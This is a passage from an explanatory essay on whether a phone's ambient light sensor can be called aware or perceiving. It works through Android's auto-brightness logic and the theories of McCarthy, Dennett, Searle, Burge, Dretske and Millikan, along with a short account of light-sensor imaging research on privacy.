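# Is a phone's light sensor aware? Definitions of perception, awareness and self-awareness, and the tests that separate them

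## What a phone's light sensor does and what the disputed words mean

An ambient light sensor is a small component, usually behind the glass near the top of a phone's screen, that measures how much light falls on the phone. The phone's software uses the measurement to brighten the screen in sunlight, so that the user can read it, and to dim it in a dark room, so that it does not dazzle.

People agree on how the sensor works but disagree on how to describe it. Engineers readily say that such a device is aware of the light. Many philosophers would deny that it even perceives the light, while under a few theories of consciousness, very simple devices could have a trace of experience. Philosophers have argued in the same way for decades about thermostats and photodiodes, which are useful examples because they have so few working parts. Once everyone agrees on what the parts do, any remaining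 disagreement must come from the definitions or the theories of mind behind them.

### From light to screen

A phone's light sensor contains a photodiode, a piece of semiconductor in which light frees electric charge. This produces a current proportional to the light. A converter on the same chip adds up the current over a short interval and turns the total into a whole number, the count. Multiplying the count by a calibration factor gives an estimate of illuminance in lux, the unit for light falling on a surface. With a hypothetical factor of 0.1 lux per count, a count of 3,000 would give 300 lux. According to the Android Open Source Project, the chip often sends its data to the rest of the phone over a standard link, I2C or SPI.

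Software uses the sensor's readings to adjust the screen's brightness. Android, Google's operating system for phones, is a convenient example because Google publishes the source code and other projects host copies of it. In Android, the program that makes these adjustments is called the automatic brightness controller. Google's engineers still revise it. For example, Cordon (2025), in *Adding Brightness Percent check to ABC*, adjusted how it handles very small changes in brightness. Its settings also differ between phones, so the numbers below describe documented versions, not every phone.

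Raw readings can jump when a hand passes over the phone or the user turns towards a lamp, and a screen that followed every reading would flicker. The controller therefore stores recent readings with their times and averages them. In the copy of the code that the e Foundation hosts, it computes one average over the last 2 seconds and another over the last 10. According to the programmers' comments, the controller uses the 10-second average to check that a change in light has lasted, but takes the new light level from the 2-second average because the slower one takes too long to reach it.

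Both are weighted averages. In the version recorded in OmniROM's *Extracting LightSensorController from ABC* (OmniROM is a variant of Android), the weight of a moment falls in a straight line with its age. With a 10-second slow window, the formula is

average = Σ(wᵢ × luxᵢ) / Σwᵢ, where wᵢ = ∫(10 − t) dt

and the integral runs over the stretch of time, t seconds ago, during which reading i was the latest one. Some sensors send data only when the light changes, so the code treats each reading as valid until the next arrives. It also extends the newest reading a tenth of a second into the future, which a comment in the code describes as "a bit of prediction".

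The controller stores the last light level it accepted and compares both averages with a threshold above that level and one below it. The defaults in Gittik's *Added hysteresis check to screen brightness* are 10 percent above for brightening and 20 percent below for dimming. For the screen to change, the readings must pass a threshold and stay past it for a set time. An older version at the e Foundation sets this time to 4 seconds for brightening and 8 for dimming. For one phone, the Android Open Source Project's *Increase the debounce 4 sec* raised the times from 2 and 4 seconds to 6 and 8, because readings in low light varied so much that the screen kept switching.

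Finally, a curve converts the accepted light level into a screen brightness in nits, the unit for light coming off a surface. Early versions of Android used one fixed brightness for each range of lux. Brown's *Use spline interpolation for auto-brightness* replaced these fixed levels with a smooth curve through a table of points.

A phone carried from an office into daylight might go from 300 lux to 20,000 lux, which are the middles of "dim indoors" and "cloudy outdoors" on the rough scale in Microsoft's *understanding and interpreting lux values*. Evolution X's *display* reproduces a brightness table that a Google engineer wrote for hardware codenamed zumapro, though the values that shipped may differ. The table pairs 245 lux with 98 nits and 403 lux with 125 nits, so by linear interpolation the screen is at about 107 nits in 300 lux. The thresholds are 330 lux for brightening and 240 lux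 for dimming.

Suppose, to keep the arithmetic simple, that the light jumps from 300 to 20,000 lux in an instant and that the waiting time is 4 seconds. The weights above then give these values:

| Seconds since the first bright reading | Fast average (lux) | Slow average (lux) | Screen (nits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,340 | 690 | 107 |
| 1 | 11,190 | 4,360 | 107 |
| 2 | 20,000 | 7,640 | 107 |
| 4 | 20,000 | 13,050 | starts to rise towards 1,228 |

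Both averages pass 330 lux with the first bright reading, so only the waiting time delays the screen's change in brightness. After 4 seconds the controller accepts the fast average, 20,000 lux, and the curve gives a target of 1,228 nits. The code does not use the slow average for the new value because that average is still far below the true level. The slow average matters more when the change is small. If the light had risen only to 335 lux, the slow average would have taken a little over 6 seconds to reach 330.

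The thresholds now move too, to 22,000 and 16,000 lux, so a thin cloud that cuts the light to 17,000 lux doesn't change the screen's brightness. Engineers call this gap between the two thresholds hysteresis. Because of it, the same reading can produce different brightness levels, depending on earlier readings. At 245 lux, a phone that had settled at 300 lux stays at about 107 nits, while one that had settled at 230 lux stays at about 95.

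The curve is nearly flat in places. A rise from 20 to 33 lux is 65 percent more light but raises the target brightness by only about 6 percent, and Gittik added a second pair of thresholds, on the screen brightness, to suppress changes of that size. The user can also override the curve by moving the brightness slider. In OmniROM's version, the controller waits 10 seconds after such a change before storing the new setting as a sample, assuming that the user is satisfied with it by then.

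### Three candidates for awareness

"The light sensor" can refer to things of very different complexity, and it's easy to switch between them mid-argument without noticing.

The smallest is the bare photodiode, whose current follows the light at each moment. It stores no past readings and has no threshold. If someone disconnected it from the rest of the phone, it would go on producing current as before, but the current would not affect any screen.

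The auto-brightness controller consists of the photodiode, the conversion, the averages, the thresholds, the curve and the link to the screen. It has a short memory and an internal value, the accepted light level, that can differ from the current reading. It also uses light readings to adjust the screen's brightness. Much of the controller is software running on a processor that does many other jobs, so it can't be removed from the phone as a separate part. This doesn't matter if awareness depends on what a system does, but it poses more of a difficulty for theories on which awareness depends on physical structure.

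The whole phone also includes a camera, microphone, motion sensors, radios and apps, and it can use the light level for more than adjusting the screen. W3C's *Ambient Light Sensor* (2021), a draft standard for web browsers, describes a way to pass the light level to web pages. Apps can also affect the screen's brightness, as in OmniROM, whose code takes account of which app is in use when it picks a brightness. Some phones also correct the reading for light from their own screen, which bears on self-awareness.

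Someone who says that a phone "knows it's dark" may not disagree with a philosopher who denies that a light sensor perceives anything. The first person usually means the controller or the phone, while the philosopher is often talking about the photodiode.

### The words

*Detection* is the least controversial term. A system detects a condition when some state of the system varies reliably with it, as the photodiode's current does with light. W3C uses the word in this sense for the light levels that the sensor reports. By this standard, even a column of mercury detects temperature. The philosopher Tyler Burge uses a narrower term, "sensory registration", for detection that also serves a biological function. A plant that turns towards a window has sensory registration, but a photodiode does not, because its function comes from an engineer rather than from evolution.

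The parties disagree about what *perception* means. On a broad definition, it is detection that guides behaviour, and the auto-brightness controller qualifies. Stricter definitions require a representation of things in the world that can be wrong about them, or conscious sensing.

*Functional awareness* means having information available and using it to guide behaviour, whether or not anything is felt. The controller has a small degree of it, because it receives the light level and uses it to adjust the screen. The bare photodiode has none, because it does not use the current it produces.

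*Experience* is the felt side of mental life, such as the way red looks or the sting of a burn. Philosophers also call it phenomenal consciousness. According to the usual formula, which Thomas Nagel made famous, a system has experience if there is something it is like to be that system. The formula relies on readers considering their own case and asking whether anything of that sort is present elsewhere. It gives no test, so it is not really a definition.

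The term *access consciousness* comes from the philosopher Ned Block, who argued in the 1990s that the word "consciousness" mixes two different ideas. One is experience, and the other is access, which means that information is available to a subject for reasoning, speech and action. In his best-known example, a person deep in conversation realises at noon that a drill has been hammering outside for some time. Block holds that the person heard the noise all along, in the sense of experiencing it, but that it became available for thought and comment only at noon. Not everyone accepts that description, and one could say instead that the person had no experience of the drill until they noticed it.

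Access consciousness requires more than functional awareness. The controller uses its light level to set the brightness of a screen, but not for reasoning or speech. A phone with a voice assistant is a harder case, because an app could read the light level and the assistant could speak it aloud. Whether that counts as access consciousness depends on whether the phone contains a subject to which the information is available, and Block's definition does not settle that for machines.

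*Self-awareness* can mean any of several abilities, ranging from the modest one of telling one's own effects from outside events to the demanding one of knowing one's own mental states. A system might have one of these and lack the others, so we learn very little from the claim that a device is or isn't self-aware until the speaker specifies which ability they mean.

### Usage already differs

These definitions are stipulations, and writers do not share them. Microsoft's *Creating Light-Aware User Interfaces*, a guide for programmers, applies "light-aware" to software that changes its display with the lighting. Its example is a navigation program that shows a detailed map indoors, a simpler, high-contrast one in sunlight, and darker colours in the evening. Nothing in the guide suggests that the laptop experiences the light. Microsoft's page on lux values uses "perception" only for people.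 It describes sensor readings as proportional to the light, and human perception as "not so straightforward" because eyes constantly adjust. Microsoft's documentation therefore allows machines awareness but not perception, which is close to the reverse of how many philosophers would rank the two words.

In 1995 the philosopher David Chalmers proposed reserving "consciousness" for experience and using "awareness" for functions such as reacting to information, integrating it and reporting it. He wanted the distinction because scientists kept announcing theories of consciousness that explained only the functions. Explaining how a system reports its internal states, he argued, leaves open why the process comes with any feeling. On this convention, one can call a device aware without implying that it has experience. But Chalmers also used "awareness" in a narrower sense, for information directly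 available to control behaviour across a whole system. The auto-brightness controller seems aware in the looser sense but probably not in the narrower one, because its light level controls so little.

In *Is Consciousness Everywhere?*, the neuroscientist Christof Koch defines consciousness as experience. He uses "awareness" and "consciousness" interchangeably because he does not find the distinction helpful. But in a 1992 interview with the magazine *Discover*, he set subjective feelings aside as perhaps beyond science and used "awareness" for the ability to respond meaningfully to a cup of coffee, by naming it or picking it up.

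When a Microsoft engineer says "the phone is aware of the light," the engineer is describing software. In Koch's later usage, the same sentence means that the phone has an experience. Evidence that the screen brightens when the light does would be enough to support the engineer's statement, but it would not establish that the phone has an experience.

The question in the title is therefore three questions. The first is whether the device detects light. It does, whether "the device" means the photodiode, the controller or the phone, and no party to the debate needs to deny this. The second is whether it perceives anything, which depends on what perception requires beyond detection and on which of the three is meant. The third is whether there is anything it is like to be the device. No description of currents, averages and thresholds can answer that without a theory of which physical systems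 have experience.

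## The view that using information is enough for awareness

A security guard who is aware of a noise can turn towards it, report it or decide to ignore it. If awareness means having information and being able to act on it, a phone that brightens its screen outdoors has a little awareness too. People who defend this view argue that we already use "aware" in this sense about one another, so anyone who won't apply the word to a machine that does the same on a small scale should explain why. They don't claim that the phone feels anything.

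### McCarthy's thermostat

In *Ascribing Mental Qualities to Machines* (1979), John McCarthy, a computer scientist and one of the founders of artificial intelligence, argued that a thermostat can have beliefs. His thermostat turns the heat off when the room is a degree above the chosen temperature, turns it on when the room is a degree below, and otherwise leaves it as it is. He ascribed three possible beliefs to it (the room is too cold, too hot or OK) and one goal, that the room should be OK. He did not ascribe to it any opinion about whether the heat is on or who won the battle of Waterloo, or any beliefs about its own beliefs.

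McCarthy set separate conditions for when ascribing beliefs to a machine is legitimate and when it is useful. It is legitimate when it expresses the same information about the machine as it would about a person. It is useful when it helps someone understand the machine, predict its behavior, or repair it. He thought the thermostat met the first condition, and he pressed the point partly to provoke. He admitted that it hardly met the second, since people understand thermostats well without mentioning beliefs.

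He also gave criteria to stop people from ascribing whatever beliefs they liked to a machine. B(s, p) means that the machine believes sentence p when it is in state s, though the machine need not contain any sentences. The criteria apply to the whole assignment B, not to each belief separately. The beliefs should be as consistent as possible and include their own obvious consequences. They should arise from observation, communication or inference, and should not change too quickly. Together with the machine's goals, they should make its behaviour roughly rational. If two assignments explain the same behaviour, the one with fewer beliefs is preferred, which rules out ascribing beliefs to stones.

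The auto-brightness controller meets these criteria fairly well. It could believe that the light is brighter than the accepted level, darker, or about the same, and it could have the goal of matching the screen to the light. Its averages and waiting times keep these beliefs from changing too quickly. The bare photodiode has no goal-directed behaviour for beliefs to explain, so the simplest account of it includes no beliefs.

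Describing a device as having beliefs is more useful when something breaks. When the upstairs of McCarthy's house was too hot, he asked whether the upstairs thermostat mistakenly believed it was cold there, or whether the furnace thermostat was mistaken about the water. Neither was mistaken, and the cause was a stuck valve. Someone whose phone stays dim in sunlight can reason the same way to work out which repair it needs. Either the phone "thinks" it is dark, perhaps because a case covers the sensor, or it "knows" that it is bright but can't raise the screen's brightness.

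One of McCarthy's examples fits awkwardly with the idea that use is what matters. If someone cuts the wires from the thermostat to the furnace, the thermostat no longer does anything with its information, but McCarthy would still say that it knows whether the room is too cold, because saying so might help with the repair. He defended this by arguing that we may describe the object as a broken control system and not merely as a collection of parts. Whether we can say the thermostat knows something then depends on what it is for as well as on what it is doing.

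### Dennett's intentional stance

McCarthy's conditions do not settle whether a system really has beliefs or whether that is only a convenient way of talking. The philosopher Daniel Dennett (1981), in *True Believers*, thought this was a false choice. He described three ways of predicting what something will do. The physical stance uses its materials and the laws of physics. The design stance relies on the assumption that it will work as designed, which is how people predict when an alarm clock will ring without knowing whether a spring or a battery drives it. The intentional stance involves treating it as a rational agent, working out what it ought to believe and want given its situation and purpose, and predicting that it will act accordingly. Dennett held that any system whose behaviour can be predicted reliably and extensively from the intentional stance is a believer, and that nothing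 more is required.

That standard looks far too generous, because one could say that a lectern wants to stay at the centre of the civilised world and believes it is already there. Dennett excluded the lectern because describing it this way lets us predict only that it will stay put, which we already knew.

Dennett also had to answer the worry that belief, on his account, is just a name for the observer's ignorance. If Martians could predict every human movement from physics alone, they could foresee exactly how a stockbroker's fingers would dial an order for 500 shares. But they would miss a real pattern unless they also saw that countless other movements would have placed the same order, with the same effect on the market. In his view, the pattern is there whether or not anyone adopts the stance that reveals it.

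He first granted the thermostat about half a dozen beliefs, then withdrew most of their content. It has no concept of heat or of a boiler, and the same mechanism, connected to other parts, could regulate the water in a tank or the speed of a train. At most, it "believes" that something is too F or too G. Similarly, the number stored in the auto-brightness controller is about light only because of what the controller is connected to. If an engineer replaced the photodiode with a humidity sensor and the screen with a fan, the same averages and thresholds, with new numbers, could keep a bathroom dry.

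Dennett then imagined improving the thermostat. He gave it an eye to spot shivering people, an ear so that someone could tell it how cold it was, and enough geography to infer the cold from being in Winnipeg in December. He also had it buy fuel from the cheapest reliable dealer and check the weather stripping. Each addition gives its internal states more sources of information or more effects on what it does, and makes the device harder to use for anything except heating a room. Eventually the only practical interpretation is that those states are about the temperature of this room. Dennett found "no magic moment" in the transition, only differences of degree, though he thought them so large that understanding a thermostat tells us little about how a person works.

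A phone could develop in the same way by combining its light sensor with its camera, clock and location. It could then tell night from a dark room at noon, or a pocket from a cinema, and respond differently to each. On Dennett's account, this would do more than a more precise sensor to strengthen the case that the phone is aware of the light.

### Awareness profiles

Both men used belief as their test case. *Just aware enough* (Meertens, Lee and Deroy, 2026) deals with awareness itself, for a practical reason. People already need to judge what delivery robots and medical software can handle, and they may not be able to wait until the dispute about machine consciousness is settled. The paper defines awareness as a system's ability to process information, store it and use it to pursue a goal. This definition leaves out experience and, unlike Block's access consciousness, doesn't require a subject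 to whom the information is available.

They set four requirements for evaluating awareness. The evaluation must suit the system's domain, because a swarm of delivery robots and a language model face different demands. It must assess several dimensions separately. It must work at any scale, so that nobody has to decide in advance whether to assess a single drone or the whole swarm. It must also predict how well the system performs particular tasks while measuring abilities that carry over between tasks. This requires a varied set of tests, because a single success could be a fluke.

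The results make up an awareness profile. The proposal has five provisional dimensions: spatial, temporal, metacognitive (monitoring one's own processing), agentive (weighing one's own possible actions) and self-awareness, here meaning only monitoring one's physical state. The paper's profiles of a robot swarm, an agricultural gripper and a network that classifies medical images are hypothetical, and Meertens and colleagues leave the choice of tests and metrics to others. They do report an experiment by Lee's group on a swarm that moved boxes. The robots had information on either a box's quadrant or its exact location, and could either only detect faults or also diagnose them. The phrase "just aware enough" reflects the finding that the robots with the most information on both counts were not the most efficient.

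An informal profile of the light sensor's two larger versions, based on their design and not on any test, might look like this:

| Dimension | Auto-brightness controller | Whole phone |
|---|---|---|
| Spatial | None; one number covers all directions | Location and orientation |
| Temporal | Tells a lasting change from a brief one | Clock, calendar and alarms |
| Metacognitive | A trace at most; it waits for readings to settle | Estimates the error in its location |
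| Agentive | Brightens, dims or does nothing | Many actions, mostly at the choice of users and apps |
| Self-awareness | On some phones, a correction for the screen's own light | Monitors battery level and temperature |

The photodiode does not meet the definition because it neither stores nor uses information. The controller does both and so seems to meet it, but Meertens and colleagues add that awareness requires reliable abilities that generalise. They exclude a thermostat that cannot adapt its response, generalise across conditions or combine temperature with other information. Early Android phones, which had one fixed brightness for each range of lux, closely resemble that thermostat. OmniROM's version stores the user's corrections and takes account of the app in use, so it adapts and combines information a little. It is a borderline case, and without agreed tests there is no way to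 tell whether it counts as aware, though the phone as a whole is a stronger candidate.

Aviation specialists have long used "awareness" in a similarly functional way. In 1988 the engineer Mica Endsley described situation awareness in terms that Meertens and colleagues summarise as three levels: perceiving the relevant features of the environment, interpreting their significance, and anticipating changes. A pilot, for example, reads the altimeter, realises that the aircraft is too low for the terrain, and foresees a collision with the ridge ahead. The controller registers the light level and compares it with thresholds, which could pass for interpretation. It barely anticipates, because the "bit of prediction" in its code only assumes that the latest reading will hold for another tenth of a second. A phone that switches to a dark theme at sunset does act on a forecast, but gets it from its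 clock and location.

Elshatlawy, Rickles and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Generalized Theory of Observers*, set a less demanding standard, which an ordinary thermostat meets. Their "minimal observer" has inputs, internal states, outputs and a boundary between itself and its environment. One rule, f(x, y), gives its next state from the current state x and the input y, and another, g(x), gives its output. Its outputs must also change the environment in a way that changes its later inputs. A thermostat does this by turning on heat that warms the air it senses. Elshatlawy and colleagues don't think that a minimal observer is necessarily conscious.

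The auto-brightness controller does not clearly meet that condition, although it is more elaborate than the thermostat. A brighter screen hardly changes the light in the room, and engineers have tried to remove the feedback loop in some phones by correcting the sensor reading for the screen's own light. The remaining feedback comes mainly from the user, who moves the slider when the brightness is wrong.

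### Information carried and information used

These definitions all depend on what a system does with information, which can be much less than its sensor supplies. A sensor with eight distinguishable levels carries at most log₂ 8 = 3 bits per reading. It carries that much only if all eight levels are equally likely and noise never turns one into another. If a phone spends half its time at one level and divides the rest equally among the other seven, the figure falls to

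H = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ = ½ × 1 + ½ × log₂ 14 ≈ 2.4 bits.

Much of the information the controller receives does not affect the screen. Once the controller has settled at 300 lux, any steady reading between 240 and 330 lux leaves the screen's brightness unchanged. At 0.1 lux per count, that range covers about 900 different counts.

Differences that do not matter for brightness can still reveal something else. Liu, Wornell and colleagues (2024), in *Imaging privacy threats from an ambient light sensor*, used a device's light sensor and screen to make pictures of a hand touching the screen, without using a camera. They displayed a known video and recorded how the light at the sensor varied as the hand reflected some of the screen's light and blocked some of it. The calculation resembles single-pixel imaging, in which a detector that measures only total brightness produces a picture by taking many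 measurements under different patterns of light. In simplified form, reading k is

yₖ = Σⱼ Pₖⱼ xⱼ + noise,

where Pₖⱼ is the known brightness of screen patch j in frame k, and xⱼ is the share of that patch's light that reaches the sensor. One reading says very little about the hand. With enough different frames, a program can solve for all the xⱼ and arrange them by position, which gives a coarse picture of the hand as seen from the screen.

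The sensor's low sensitivity and heavy rounding made this difficult, so Liu and colleagues added a step that estimates the unrounded values and a neural network that removes noise using what natural images usually look like. They demonstrated the method on an ordinary Android tablet, where it recovered touches and hand gestures, but acknowledged that its resolution and speed were limited. In a report excerpted in Slashdot's *Mobile Device Ambient Light Sensors Can Be Used To Spy On Users*, the researcher Lukasz Olejnik judged the method too cumbersome for mass attacks because it takes minutes to acquire an image.

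A rough calculation shows why many readings are necessary. If nothing is known beforehand about a black-and-white picture of 32 by 32 patches, it takes 1,024 bits to describe, so a sensor that carries 3 bits per reading would need at least 342 readings. Assumptions about what hands look like reduce the number, while noise increases it. According to MIT EECS's *Study: Smart devices' ambient light sensors pose imaging privacy risk*, the team recommended that operating systems reduce the sensor's precision and speed and let users refuse apps access to it. Automatic brightness would probably still work, since it ignores most of the fine detail.

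On the view that awareness is the use of information, the controller is not aware of the hand, even though the hand affects its readings. The case is stronger for the imaging program, because it extracts the hand's shape. But if the program only sends the picture to a spy, it seems more like a pair of binoculars, because it is the spy who acts on the information.

### Searle's objection

The philosopher John Searle thought that people speak metaphorically when they say that any such device knows something. In *Minds, Brains, and Programs* (1980), he wrote that people say an automatic door "knows when to open because of its photoelectric cell" because they extend their own purposes to their tools. In his view, this way of speaking is not evidence that the door knows anything.

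Searle objected to McCarthy's view that thermostats have beliefs. He held that the study of the mind begins from the fact that people have beliefs and that thermostats, telephones and adding machines don't, so a theory that denies this refutes itself. If the theory were right, "the mind is everywhere", and it could no longer explain what distinguishes minds from thermostats and livers, which is what it was supposed to explain. Searle acknowledged that he was asserting this without argument, and a defender of McCarthy could answer that theories sometimes overturn the examples they began from. But anyone who rejects an example this obvious needs to show what is gained by doing so.

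In *Comments on Searle's "Minds, Brains and Programs"* (1980), McCarthy denied that his view put minds everywhere. He ascribed beliefs to a system only when doing so was the best way to express what someone knows about it, which excludes telephones and light switches and only sometimes includes thermostats. He compared the thermostat to the numbers 0 and 1. Nobody would need a number system just to count sets with one member or none, but a number system without 0 and 1 would be worse.

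Another reply is that awareness comes in degrees, and that a thermostat has very little of it while people have a lot. Searle anticipated this reply. He said he understood English fully, French less well and German less well still, but that his adding machine understood nothing at all. A gradual series from thermostats to people doesn't show that the thermostat has some awareness, just as being able to turn a bald man into a hairy one by adding single hairs doesn't show that the bald man had a little hair to begin with. Dennett's improved thermostats show that there may be no sharp line between systems with and without awareness, but not that the simple thermostat has any. Meertens and colleagues call awareness gradable and still don't count the simple thermostat as aware.

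The reply from prediction is harder to dismiss because one can test it on the phone. McCarthy gave the example of telling a child that a candle under the thermostat will fool it into thinking the room is too hot. The child will correctly expect the furnace to shut off. Similarly, someone who covers a phone's light sensor with a thumb might say, "It will think it's dark and dim the screen." If the thumb stays there for only three seconds, the prediction fails on a phone that waits eight seconds before dimming. One can still attribute a belief to the phone by adding that it isn't convinced until the darkness has lasted, but the eight-second figure comes from the design. For this device, one can predict everything from the design stance that one can from the intentional stance, and more accurately.

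*Comments on Dennett from a Cautious Ally* turns this into a general condition. An animal looks for food in many ways and in response to many cues, and no single chemical explanation covers all and only those cases. Saying that the animal wants food and does what it thinks will provide it therefore identifies something the cases have in common that the mechanisms do not. In a simple thermostat, one mechanism explains every closing of the switch, so attributing beliefs to the thermostat does not unify the cases any further. The same is true of the controller.

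McCarthy partly answered this by pointing out that thermostats measure temperature in many different ways, yet the same three beliefs can be ascribed to all of them. Phones also vary in their sensors, waiting times and brightness curves, and "it thinks it's bright out" applies to nearly all of them. But so does "it adjusts the screen to the surrounding light", which is a description from the design stance and mentions no beliefs. The intentional stance would be more useful for a phone that could detect the same light level by several independent routes and act on it in many ways, as Dennett's improved thermostat does with temperature.

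Searle's objection is weaker against functional awareness than against belief, because calling the controller aware in that sense doesn't imply that it has beliefs like those of Searle's spouse and children. McCarthy claimed more than functional awareness in his remark to the child. Saying that a candle fools the thermostat means that the thermostat is wrong about the room's temperature, not just that the candle has warmed the thermostat. Successful prediction alone doesn't show that a device can be wrong about anything.

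## The view that perception requires more than detection

Many philosophers who deny that a phone's light sensor perceives anything hold that perceiving means representing things beyond one's own surface and being right or wrong about them. A device can respond to light very precisely without doing that. For example, when a thumb covers the sensor, the reading falls almost to zero while the room stays as bright as before. The reading is correct about the light reaching the sensor, so although most people would say that the phone has made a mistake, it has made one only if the reading is about something further away.

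### Burge's distinction

Burge defended this view in *Origins of Objectivity* (2010). He distinguishes perception from sensory registration by whether a state has accuracy conditions, the circumstances in which it would be correct. A perception of a cup on the left, for example, is accurate only if there is a cup on the left. In *Reply to Block* (2014), Burge writes that the earliest states of a perceptual system have no accuracy conditions and only register information.

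Anyone can assign accuracy conditions to a thermostat by declaring its state correct when the room is cold. According to the review of the book in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, Burge regards such conditions as trivial because "invoking them gains no empirical traction". The thermostat's mechanism already explains why the heat came on. But when psychologists explain why a distant car looks car-sized although its image on the retina is tiny, they describe how the visual system gets the size right and under what conditions it gets it wrong. Burge thinks that this kind of explanation requires the notion of accuracy.

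Vision needs such an explanation because many different scenes can produce the same pattern of light on the retina. For example, a small object nearby can produce the same image as a large one far away. Burge holds that perceptual systems solve this problem with perceptual constancies, which are capacities to represent a property as the same even when the stimulation it causes changes a great deal. He was sure that constancies are sufficient for perception and conjectured that they are also necessary.

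By Burge's standard, perceivers need no language or concepts, and much of perception is unconscious. The processes behind the constancies are automatic, and Burge thinks a visual system follows principles without representing them, just as the solar system follows Kepler's laws without representing them. Running a fixed program therefore doesn't by itself disqualify a phone.

The standard is strict in other ways. *Critical notice of Origins of Objectivity* (Coliva, 2012) reports that Burge found constancies in vision, hearing and touch but not in smell or taste, and that he concluded that smell and taste are not forms of perception. Few people would say that they don't perceive coffee when they smell it. If people turned out to represent the coffee as unchanged while its smell grows stronger or weaker, Burge would have to count smell as perception. He develops the account further in *Perception*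 (2022), where he treats perception as the most primitive type of representational mind. On that view, saying that a phone perceives would credit it with a basic kind of mind.

### White paper and grey paper

Seeing the shade of a surface is a good example of the problem that constancies solve, because the physics is simple. For a matte surface,

luminance = illuminance × reflectance / π.

Illuminance is in lux. Reflectance is the fraction of incoming light that the surface sends back, and luminance, in nits, is the light that leaves the surface towards the viewer. The π is there because a matte surface scatters light in all directions.

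In an office at 300 lux, white paper that reflects 80 percent of the light has a luminance of 300 × 0.8 / π, or about 76.4 nits. Grey paper that reflects 20 percent has the same luminance by a bright window at 1,200 lux. A sensor pointed at either sheet receives the same signal. That signal gives one equation with two unknowns, illuminance and reflectance, and any pair whose product is 240 satisfies it. A more sensitive sensor would measure the 76.4 nits more precisely, but its reading would still be the same for both sheets.

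A second surface in the same light does help:

| Scene | Light (lux) | Lighter sheet | Darker sheet |
|---|---|---|---|
| White and grey paper in the office | 300 | 76.4 nits | 19.1 nits |
| White and grey paper by the window | 1,200 | 305.6 nits | 76.4 nits |
| Mid-grey and dark grey paper (40 and 10 percent) | 600 | 76.4 nits | 19.1 nits |

A luminance of 76.4 nits comes from the lighter sheet in the office but from the darker sheet by the window. The ratio of the two sheets' luminances is 4 to 1 in both places, because the illuminance cancels out of the ratio when the same light falls on both sheets.

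The ratio gives only relative shades, however, and the mid-grey and dark grey sheets in the last row also have a ratio of 4 to 1. In *Burge's Defense of Perceptual Content*, Ganson, Bronner and Kerr describe Gilchrist's anchoring theory, according to which the human visual system treats the highest luminance in view as white. If white means 80 percent, this rule gives the right answer in the first two scenes but the wrong one in the last, because the two greys produce exactly the same signals as white and grey paper in the office. The rule explains why people usually see shades correctly and predicts when they won't. A rule that assumed equal light on both sheets would also go wrong when a shadow fell across one of them.

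The ambient light sensor cannot make this comparison, because it adds up the light from all directions into one number. It also can't tell a weak lamp nearby from a strong one farther away. A lamp of 300 candela (a measure of how strongly it shines in one direction) one metre away gives 300 lux, and so does a lamp of 1,200 candela two metres away.

The auto-brightness controller resembles a system with constancy in that it keeps the screen steady while its readings vary, but its thresholds also keep the screen the same when the light in the room has changed a little. Its waiting time seems closer to constancy, because when a hand passes over the phone for three seconds, the signal changes but the room's light and the screen do not. But as Ganson and colleagues point out, a system with size constancy must be able to distinguish a change in an object's size from a change in its distance, which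 can affect the image in the same way. The controller cannot distinguish a hand from a three-second power cut, and ignores both because they are brief.

Phones that correct for light from their own screens come closer to perception. Suppose the sensor reads 25 lux and the software attributes 5 of those to the screen. If the screen then brightens, the reading might rise to 30 and the screen's calculated share to 10, so the estimate of the outside light stays at 20. The phone separates two causes of one signal and keeps a stable estimate of one of them. Burge could reply that the estimate still concerns only the light arriving at the phone, not anything beyond it, though that reply depends on what the reading is about.

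### What the covered sensor is wrong about

The sensor's reading could represent at least three things: the light at the sensor, the light on the screen or the light in the room. If a thumb covers the sensor, the reading is wrong about the screen and the room. If a book casts its shadow over the whole phone, the reading is right about the screen and wrong only about the room. The reading is right about the light at the sensor in both cases.

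The philosopher Fred Dretske tried to explain how a physical state could be wrong about anything. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content* (2004) explains, he began with indication. A state R indicates a condition C only if C actually holds and, given normal background conditions, R guarantees that it does. A state therefore can't indicate something falsely. If a thumb covers the phone's light sensor in a lit room, for example, the near-zero reading does not indicate a dark room, because the room isn't dark.

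Dretske therefore proposed that a state represents what it has the *function* of indicating. A thing can have a function and fail to perform it. A fuel gauge stuck at "full" still has the function of indicating how much fuel is left, so its reading can be wrong. If the light sensor has the function of indicating the room's brightness, the covered sensor misrepresents the room.

But one could equally say that the sensor's function is to indicate the light at its own surface, in which case it has made no error. Dretske found the same ambiguity in bacteria that steer by internal magnets. Any simple system with only one way of detecting a distant condition does so by detecting something nearer, so its function can be described either way. When people perceive a chair across the room, however, they represent the chair and not the light reflected from it. Schulte (2018), in *Perceiving the World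 Outside*, treats this as a basic problem for theories that explain what a state represents by its causes.

Adding sensors only partly solves the problem. A phone could check a dark reading against its camera and a proximity sensor, which detects objects close to the screen, making it less likely to mistake a thumb for a dark room. But someone could still describe the combined state as indicating certain patterns at the sensors, without mentioning the room. Dretske responded by requiring that a creature be able to learn any number of new ways of detecting the same distant thing, so that nobody could list all the nearer signals. The auto-brightness controller clearly fails this requirement. OmniROM's version learns which brightness the user prefers, but it doesn't learn new ways of detecting how bright the room is. However, the requirement seems to rule out error in any perceptual system that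 an animal is born with, and Dretske later appears to have dropped it as a general condition.

Ruth Millikan, another philosopher, looked at how a system uses a state instead of at what causes it. When a frog's eye detects a small dark moving thing, its tongue shoots out. This feeds the frog only if the thing is food, so in Millikan's view the state represents food, even though the eye responds to size, shade and movement. If we extend her approach to the phone, the best candidate for what the sensor's state represents is the light on the screen. Matching the brightness to that light makes the text readable, and the light in the rest of the room matters only as far as it reaches the screen. The thumb then causes a real error but the book's shadow does not, which seems right for a device whose job is to keep a screen readable.

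Burge rejects the whole strategy because he thinks inaccuracy differs from failure to perform a function. An animal might benefit from a predator detector that goes off too often, if the false alarms make the animal stronger and more agile. Likewise, if a factory fault made a phone's light readings 10 percent too high and its users preferred the brighter screen, the phone would do its job better because its readings were wrong. In an interview, *Anti-Individualism and Perceptual Representation* (2014), Burge said that the job of perceptual states is "to get something right, not to get something done".

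This shows that the phone's overall success can't be the standard of accuracy, but it doesn't show that functions are irrelevant to error. To call the faulty phone's readings 10 percent too high, we must already have decided what they should measure, and the sensor's purpose is the obvious guide. A defender of functions can accept the point about overall success and distinguish the sensor's job of measuring light from the phone's job of pleasing its user.

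### Adding constancy to function

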